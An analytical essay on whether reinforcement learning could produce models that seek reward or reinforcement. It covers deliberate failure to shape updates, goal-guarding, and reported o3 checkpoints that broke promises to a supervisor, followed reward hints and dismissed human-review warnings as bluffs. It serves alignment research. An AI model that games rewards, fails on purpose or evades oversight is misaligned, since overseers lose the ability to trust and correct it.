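### Wanting to stay the same

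Redwood Research also describes "influence-seekers", patterns of thought that seek to shape what the AI does and will give up reward if that helps them persist. An influence-seeker that already produces the successes on a mastered task has most of what it seeks there, because it aims for its behaviour to occur often and an update of zero does not make that behaviour less frequent.

Unlike a policy that seeks large updates, a policy that wanted to keep its goals unchanged would prefer groups with identical rewards, because their advantages are all zero. Carlsmith calls a model with this aim "goal-guarding" when the aim is part of a strategy for gaining power, and he doubts that performing well in training would reliably protect a model's goals from change. Zero advantages on one prompt would not protect them, because updates from other prompts change the same weights.

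The table compares the main cases when the other seven rollouts in a group of eight succeed.

| What the policy wants | Group it likes best | Its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| A high advantage for its own rollout | it succeeds, the rest fail | succeed |
| More reward than its siblings | it succeeds, the rest fail | succeed |
| A large update of either sign | half succeed | fail |
| Gains to its own rollout, ignoring losses | it succeeds, the rest fail | indifferent |
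| Gains to any rollout, ignoring losses | half succeed | fail |
| Gains in later groups, if training skips mastered prompts | one that brings the prompt back | fail occasionally |

### A trait that every rollout shares

Whether training would keep any of these preferences depends partly on whether all the rollouts have it. Let t be 1 for a rollout that shows some trait, such as reasoning about how the update will treat it, and 0 for one that doesn't. Averaging the advantages of the rollouts with the trait over the whole group gives the net push on it:

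(1/G) · Σ A_i t_i = corr(r, t) · std(t)

The first factor on the right is the correlation between the trait and the reward, and the second is the standard deviation of the trait within the group. If every rollout has the trait, its standard deviation is zero and the pushes cancel, however high the rewards are. The trait becomes more common only if some rollouts have it and succeed more often than those without it.

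Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight reason about reinforcement. Three of them succeed, and one of the other four succeeds. Half the group succeeds, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The advantages of the four rollouts that reason about reinforcement sum to +2, or +0.25 per rollout in the group.

A useful trait also spreads more slowly as it becomes more common. The trait's standard deviation across rollouts is 0.5 when half of them have it and about 0.1 when 99% do. On a mastered prompt where every rollout succeeds, the push is zero because the rewards don't vary, even if the trait does. If a preference for reinforcement helps a policy succeed, training on tasks the policy sometimes fails strengthens that preference.

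Under the same formula, the update discourages acting on a wish to fail but has much less effect on the wish itself. If all eight rollouts consider failing on purpose and one goes through with it, the reasoning they share gets seven advantages of +0.38 and one of −2.65, which cancel. The decision to fail appears only in the failed rollout, so it gets the full −2.65.

In practice, the decision and the reasoning before it are harder to separate, because gradient descent changes weights, and some of the same weights may help produce both. Training could weaken both, or it could teach the policy that failing isn't worth it and leave the underlying preference in place.

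### How strongly training opposes deliberate failure

The toy policy with two possible answers, whose one weight sets the log-odds of success, shows how hard training pushes against failure. A success with advantage A moves the log-odds by A(1 − p), and a failure moves them by −A·p. With the group's mean as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of 1 − m and each failure has −m. The average step over the group is therefore

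m(1 − m)(1 − p) + (1 − m)m·p = m(1 − m)

This is never negative. Every group that contains both outcomes makes success more likely, and no group makes it less likely. Averaged over all the groups that the policy might produce, the step is

(1 − 1/G) · p(1 − p)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the step for each group becomes √(m(1 − m)), which is also never negative. The table gives the expected steps for groups of sixteen.

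| Success rate | Groups with both outcomes | Average step, mean baseline | Average step, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.084 | 0.256 |
| 99% | 15% | 0.0093 | 0.037 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.00094 | 0.0039 |

Of the cases in the table, training acts most strongly against a policy that prefers large updates and deliberately fails half the time to get them. Those updates remove the failures that produced them. As the success rate rises, the updates shrink, so the policy loses both the behaviour and the large updates it brought.

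Rare failures are much harder to remove. Once failures are uncommon, training pushes against them roughly in proportion to how often they occur, and the same change in log-odds also removes fewer of them. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes nearly ten times as many groups as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

If a policy fails one time in 1,000, on average about one in 63 groups of sixteen contains a failure. A run that visits a prompt 20 times has only a 27% chance of sampling any failure on it. A preference for failure that appeared this rarely, and only on one prompt, could easily last through the run.

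A general preference for failing on mastered tasks would be more exposed to correction by training. A batch of 512 groups contains 8,192 rollouts, so a policy that deliberately failed once in 1,000 rollouts would do so about eight times per batch. If the failures have a common cause, the updates against them can add up across prompts.

Dynamic sampling concentrates those pushes into fewer batches. If every prompt had a success rate of 99.9% and all the failures were deliberate, DAPO would need about 32,000 prompts and more than half a million rollouts to fill one buffer of 512 groups. Every group in that buffer would contain a deliberate failure, and each of those failures would get a negative advantage. Plain GRPO would spread the same kind of correction over about 63 times as many batches.

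An entropy bonus would not preserve the preference for mixed outcomes in the toy case. Its effect on the log-odds also fades in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, apart from a factor that grows slowly. At a success rate of 99.9% and a typical coefficient of 0.001, the bonus pushes towards failure with less than one-hundredth of the strength of the mean-baseline step towards success. Updates from other prompts are more likely to interfere, because they need not fade as the model masters this one.

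None of this affects a preference that the policy never acts on. A policy that would prefer to fail, but always succeeds because it expects a penalty for failing, gets the same rewards as a policy without that preference. Carlsmith discusses a related idea, which he credits to Katja Grace, that once a model behaves well in training whatever its final goal is, training no longer holds that goal in place, and the goal might "float around" under other pressures. Redwood Research suggests that reasoning never used in training might atrophy. In either case, an unexpressed preference for failure could disappear without any reward acting against it, but neither Carlsmith nor Redwood says how long that would take.

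### Does wanting to be trained on survive training?

A disagreement about reward between two AI safety researchers is directly relevant to dynamic sampling. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the AI Alignment Forum, Ngo argued that reward is an awkward goal for a policy to keep after training. If developers deployed a policy that wanted reward, and they didn't intend to give it any, its main priority would be to persuade them to add the current episode to the training data. Ngo thought the developers would probably notice this.

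Paul Christiano, first author of a 2017 paper on training models from human preferences, replied that training would not produce such a policy. Updates use only the episodes included in training. If a policy gave up reward to get an episode included, it would score worse on those episodes, and gradient descent would select against the behaviour. He expected training to favour a policy that maximises reward on the assumption that the episode is in the training data.

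Ngo answered that inclusion in the training data can depend on what the policy does. Suppose developers credibly tell an agent that they will train on its data only if it misbehaves badly. An agent that maximises reward conditional on inclusion would then misbehave just enough to be included, as if inclusion were a goal in its own right.

Christiano replied that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward once the developers trained on it. The update would move the policy towards ignoring how its behaviour affects whether its data is used for training, and towards acting as though the data would be used anyway. He agreed that the resulting behaviour is hard to sum up in a short sentence. He was clearest that the policy would learn not to give up reward for a better chance of being trained on.

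Redwood Research notes in its essay on fitness-seekers that it uses the word "conditioning" for a different question, which is whether a policy keeps acting as if it were in training when the evidence indicates that it has been deployed. Christiano asks whether a policy would give up reward in order to be trained on.

His rule is simple to apply when developers pick episodes at random, because the policy's behavior can't affect the choice. Dynamic sampling is closer to Ngo's example. DAPO trains on a group only if its results are mixed, so each rollout helps determine whether the group is used.

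As long as the siblings sometimes fail, the conditional rule still favors success. Suppose a group has sixteen rollouts and each sibling succeeds 99% of the time. If the remaining rollout succeeds, the group is included only when at least one sibling fails, and the rollout's expected advantage is then +0.27. If it fails, the group is almost certainly included, and its expected advantage is −3.70. Given inclusion, success therefore yields both higher reward and higher advantage. This holds even as the siblings' success rate approaches 100%, because the advantage of an included success never falls below +0.26.

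If the siblings never fail, a successful rollout always belongs to a unanimous group, which DAPO discards, so "reward given inclusion" is undefined for success. Only failure would get the group included, so a policy that followed the rule literally would fail, even though failure earns no reward. If all sixteen rollouts followed the rule, they would all fail, and DAPO would discard that unanimous group too.

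Ngo is therefore right that maximising reward conditional on inclusion is not always a sensible goal. But his counterexample does not show that training would preserve a policy that fails in order to be included. When a lone failure gets a group into the batch, the update makes that failure less likely. If the policy never fails, the filter discards every group for the prompt, so the reward neither strengthens nor weakens any tendency to seek inclusion.

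## Whether a model could come to want reinforcement, and what has been measured

The reinforcement-seeker has so far been a hypothetical policy. The case that training could produce one rests on a general argument about motives, and the relevant experiments were designed to detect an interest in reward, not in reinforcement.

### Why reward may not be special

The argument comes from Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, which begins with reasons to take reward-seeking seriously. The aim of scoring well applies to every training task, so success on any task can strengthen it, while a habit that helps only with sorting lists gets stronger only when there are lists to sort. Scoring well is also a more direct aim than behaving well now to gain power later, which takes an extra step of reasoning. That step may fade if it never changes what the model does in training.

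A model that wanted each of its actions reinforced, or wanted developers to deploy it, would also have one aim for all tasks and could also pursue it directly. The essay therefore groups these aims with reward in one family. It names two alternatives outside the family that could perform equally well in training. Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some further goal, and "kludges" are patchworks of narrower drives.

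This argument gives readers reason to find reinforcement-seeking and similar motivations plausible only if they already find reward-seeking plausible. The essay says it is far from certain that any fitness-seeker will arise.

### Where reinforcement comes in the chain

The essay arranges motives along the causal chain from an action to the deployed model's behaviour, and describes three main types.

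A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be shorter than a transcript. For example, if developers score a model's solution and its confession of any cheating separately, the confession is its own episode.

A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the rewards that follow its current action. Suppose a program earns one point for passing a test halfway through and another when it is finished. Without discounting, an action before the halfway test has a return of 2, and an action after it has a return of 1 because the first point no longer counts. The essay suggests that this narrow focus might make a takeover less likely, since no single action could accomplish one, but it puts little weight on this because the model could still find ways to collude across actions.

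A deployment influence seeker wants to be the one doing the work after training ends, and it will give up reward to get there.

The essay treats return as the measure of reinforcement, but GRPO converts returns into advantages before updating the model. A reinforcement-seeker therefore belongs between the return-seeker and the influence-seeker.

| Aim | What one more success brings when all the siblings succeed |
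|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | 1 |
| Return on the action | 1 |
| Reinforcement | 0 |
| Influence in deployment | no direct gain, though a good record may help |

The essay favours return over reward as a model's aim because return "screens off" reward: once the return is known, the reward doesn't help predict how strongly training will reinforce the action. Under GRPO, the same reasoning would favour advantage over return, because only the advantage enters the update, and in a group of eight a return of 1 can come with an advantage of +2.65, +0.38 or 0. But training can favour one aim over another only if they lead to different actions, and aiming at advantage seldom leads to different actions than aiming at return.

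### An aim at something the model never sees

In GRPO, the policy does not receive its reward as input. Nor does it receive the other responses sampled for the same prompt, on which the advantage also depends. It may seem odd that training could lead a policy to pursue the advantage.

As with reward, though, a policy doesn't need to see the advantage to pursue it. It would be enough to have a concept of the advantage and some belief about what raises it. That belief is easy to form, because whatever raises a rollout's reward also raises its advantage if its siblings' results are fixed.

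This answers only part of the objection. Training corrects a policy's false beliefs about the grader because they lower its score. If the policy wrongly believes that the grader ignores missing units, the answers that omit them score below their siblings, and the update makes the omission rarer. A false belief about whether the siblings will succeed usually doesn't lower the score, because success is the better choice whether the policy expects all seven to succeed or none. Training therefore gives it little reason to learn which is true. A reinforcement-seeker could become very good at predicting its grader while having only a rough idea of when its successes go unreinforced.

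There is some evidence that at least one model had only a rough idea of reward and training. In a 2026 post, OpenAI describes "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in a task. OpenAI examined checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of its o3 model from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training, and found that explicit reasoning about reward increased over that stretch. In one transcript, the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and in another it called the same situation both an evaluation and a training environment. A score in an evaluation doesn't lead to an update, so a model that doesn't distinguish evaluation from training can hardly be aiming at reinforcement in particular. But o3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may draw finer distinctions.

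### Two aims that produce the same answers

Within a group, the rollout with the higher reward always has the higher advantage. A model that wants reward and one that wants reinforcement would therefore give the same answer to almost any prompt, and the same answers produce the same update.

This counts against expecting a model to seek reinforcement, since training doesn't especially encourage that motive, but for the same reason training wouldn't remove it. A reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker differ most clearly in whether they would shorten an overlong answer on a mastered prompt, and they differ there only because DAPO will probably discard the group. When it does, neither the short answer nor the long one affects the weights, so training cannot favour either motive.

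If behaviour doesn't determine which motive a model develops, the outcome depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", the properties other than performance that make some motives more likely than others. These probably favour reward-seeking, though they don't rule out a reinforcement-seeker. A reward-seeker needs some understanding of the grader, while a reinforcement-seeker also needs some idea of how the grader's scores become updates. Stories and essays about AIs that want reward are probably far more common than ones about AIs that want a high advantage.

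### Habits instead of an aim

A policy might aim at neither reward nor reinforcement. It could learn to check signs in algebra, read error messages and test edge cases in code, and score just as well as a policy that thought about its grader. An aim at reward or reinforcement has to contribute something beyond these habits. If it adds only a disposition to do well on the task, training can strengthen that disposition directly.

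The usual reply is that an aim carries over from one task to another, while many habits do not. Alignment researchers have explored this with toy models that treat training as a race. Suppose a fraction q of rollouts reason about what will earn reward, and these succeed with probability s. The others rely on habit and succeed with probability l. The overall success rate is

q · s + (1 − q) · l

Training that raises this rate changes the log-odds of the reward-focused reasoning in proportion to

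q(1 − q)(s − l)

The reasoning spreads as long as it works better than habit, but slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, practice improves the habits. Once they work as well as the reasoning (l catches up with s), the reasoning stops spreading.

The reasoning is more likely to spread when there are more kinds of task. If it transfers perfectly and the habits don't transfer at all, every task strengthens the reasoning, but each habit improves only with practice on its own task. Assume that s is fixed at 0.9, l starts at 0.5, and both kinds of learning proceed at the same rate. If 1% of rollouts reason about reward at the start, it takes about 60 kinds of task for the reasoning to reach half of all rollouts before the habits catch up. If only 0.1% do, it takes about 570.

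The numbers depend entirely on these assumptions, most importantly that thinking about reward helps. The model also doesn't represent what the reasoning is about. If rollouts with reasoning about reinforcement succeed as often as rollouts with reasoning about reward, the same equations apply to both, and whichever kind starts out more common has the better chance of spreading.

### What cheating does and doesn't show

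Models often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs of the tests into the program. Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward strengthens behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal, says this cheating doesn't show that models want reward. He distinguishes between satisfying a task's specification in an unintended way and trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Almost all the cheating that people had observed by 2025 was of the first kind, which a simple habit could produce.

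Turner doesn't think a model's written reasoning settles the question either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward for itself or as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AIs.

He has nevertheless become less sceptical since 2022. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task.

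Turner's distinction applies even more strongly to reinforcement. If a model can cheat on a test without wanting reward, its cheating is even weaker evidence that it wants an update. Better evidence would come from changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran that experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

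To change the belief, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, about 4,600 for each belief. For example, one copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions.

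The opposing preference was needed because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that wrote comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. Stating in the documents that users want loops rules out that explanation.

The main measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

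Here R₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, R₂ is the rate when the grader prefers loops, and logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model's output shifts toward the grader's preference.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from the o3 run that OpenAI's post describes. They used three choices of coding style and the six possible pairs of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With each preference also reversed, this gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from the end of the run sided with the grader more than those from the beginning, whichever party the documents set against it. When the documents left the grader out, the gaps between parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become more obedient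 to whatever the documents described.

Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to want completion | Broke it when the grader was said to want honesty | Difference in log-odds |
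|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned from the documents, so the large change was the fall to 9%. That fall shows that a belief about the grader could make this model keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

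Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they partly knew. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The method was less successful with a model that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

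This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can drive behaviour, though the trend over training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. It doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a reinforcement-seeker, because the documents vary what the grader rewards but never whether its scores lead to an update. A reinforcement-seeker would follow the grader too, since that is how a rollout outscores the others on the same prompt. The researchers' definition of a grader also includes evaluation graders and monitors in deployment, which may not change any weights.

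### A hint about reward in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests the same o3 run in a simpler way. A field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the instructions. The researchers count how often the model follows the hint.

The late checkpoint followed the hint consistently more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had also gone through safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was named "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not just obeying any conspicuous field. The late checkpoint also decoded a hint that the researchers had written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language.

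Warnings reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. It also did so when told that a person would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of those cases, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff.

Commenters disagreed about how to interpret this. One said of the model that "we can't tell what it is", because its convoluted reasoning could support almost any interpretation, and so disputed the common reaction that it was merely a reward-on-the-episode seeker and therefore less worrying. Another argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would give itself away so easily, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid getting caught. Someone replied that a model with longer-term aims might reasonably expect no serious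 consequences from cheating in a toy test.

The test also doesn't settle whether the model wanted reward or reinforcement. The hint offers a higher score and doesn't mention siblings or updates, so a model with either motive would have reason to follow it. The warning about human review comes closer to distinguishing them, because a model that wanted its behaviour reinforced should worry that a reviewer would train against it. A model that wanted reward only in the current episode wouldn't need to worry about that. But a model that thought the warning was a bluff would have no reason to worry, whichever it wanted.

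The lower rate in the released o3 is also hard to interpret. On a different test, where the model could falsify logs, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model. Its researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing the reasoning down.

### A test that would separate the two motives

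An experiment that separates reward from reinforcement has to hold one fixed while varying the other. Using a mastered task is one way to do this.

Suppose developers let a model choose between two problems, one it solves 99% of the time and one it solves 50% of the time. A success scores 0.50 on the easier problem and 0.99 on the harder one, so the expected reward is 0.495 either way. The developers tell the model these figures and explain that they will compare its answer with seven others to the same problem and discard the group if all eight get the same score. In half the trials they say that they will use the result to update the model, and in the other half that they will only record it, and everything they tell the model must be true.

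The seven siblings receive the chosen problem directly, so the decision appears only in the rollout under test, and that rollout's advantage applies to the decision as well. Each trial should start from the same saved weights. Otherwise, updates from earlier trials could train the choices that the experiment measures.

This choice would reveal a policy that counts gains and ignores losses, because its expected gain is 0.46 on the harder problem and only 0.03 on the mastered one. It would also reveal a policy that favors large updates of either sign. It wouldn't reveal a reinforcement-seeking policy that weighs gains against losses, because a rollout that is no better than the others in its group has an expected advantage of zero on both problems.

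To detect that policy, the developers can run the siblings first and tell the model their results. They can then compare two problems that the model solves half the time, where by chance only one of the seven siblings succeeded on the first and six succeeded on the second. Each of these results occurs in about one in 18 sets of seven, so suitable pairs are easy to collect. The model's expected reward is the same on both problems, but its expected advantage is +0.68 on the first and −0.68 on the second. A reward-seeker has no reason to prefer the first problem, and it will prefer the second if it takes the results as a sign of difficulty.

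| Hypothesis | Mastered or harder problem, with an update | One or six successful siblings, with an update | Either choice, without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | no preference | no preference, or six | same as with an update |
| Reinforcement-seeker that weighs gains against losses | no preference | one | no preference |
| Policy that counts only gains | harder | one | no preference |
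| Policy that likes large updates | harder | no preference | no preference |
| Habits without either aim | whatever the habits favour | whatever the habits favour | same as with an update |

The most informative result is how much the model's choices change when there is no update. A model might prefer the mastered problem because it is risk-averse, but that preference should be the same in both conditions. Before varying the update, developers could also adjust the scores until the model chose each problem equally often. Redwood Research proposes a similar search for the point of indifference in its essay on satisfying AI preferences. Developers would need roughly 400 choices in each condition to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 60%.

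Another approach would extend the "honest tests" in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, in which developers give an AI real control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Developers could also let it edit the advantages. A reward-seeker would raise its reward, but a reinforcement-seeker that understood GRPO would raise its own advantage or lower the rewards of the other responses in its group, because raising all eight rewards to 1 produces no reinforcement.

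### What could mislead the test

The most serious problem is that the model may not believe what it is told. If a reinforcement-seeker suspects that any result might be used to update it, or acts as though it is in training whatever the evidence, it will choose the same way in both conditions and look like a policy that doesn't seek reinforcement. The o3 checkpoint that dismissed a warning as a bluff shows that this concern is practical.

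A model might be more willing to believe developers who have a record of keeping promises. Instead of telling the model the truth in the prompt, developers could also adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used. They would train one copy of the model on invented documents in which scores on algebra problems are used to update the model and scores on geometry problems are not, and train another copy on documents with the reverse. The two copies should then make different choices if the model seeks reinforcement, but not if it seeks reward. This depends on the model recalling the documents at the right moment, and the researchers found that recall was unreliable in some of their tests.

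A model could also choose the harder problem, or the one that six of seven siblings failed, because it likes a challenge. That preference should remain when there is no update, just as a person who enjoys hard problems enjoys them whether or not anyone records the result. If it disappears, a taste for challenge doesn't explain it.

Role-play is harder to exclude. A model that reads about advantages and updates may act like the kind of AI it associates with that description, and it would stop when the prompt said there would be no update. A partial check is to tell the model that the update will use the same positive advantage whatever the result. The siblings' scores then don't affect the advantage, so a reinforcement-seeker should lose its preference for the problem where only one sibling succeeded. A model that responds only to the word "update" might keep that preference, though a capable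 role-playing model could work out that a reinforcement-seeker would lose it and act accordingly.

The role could also be an assistant with no wants at all. Redwood Research's essay on satisfying AI preferences reports a trial of its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two samples it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it declined to choose.
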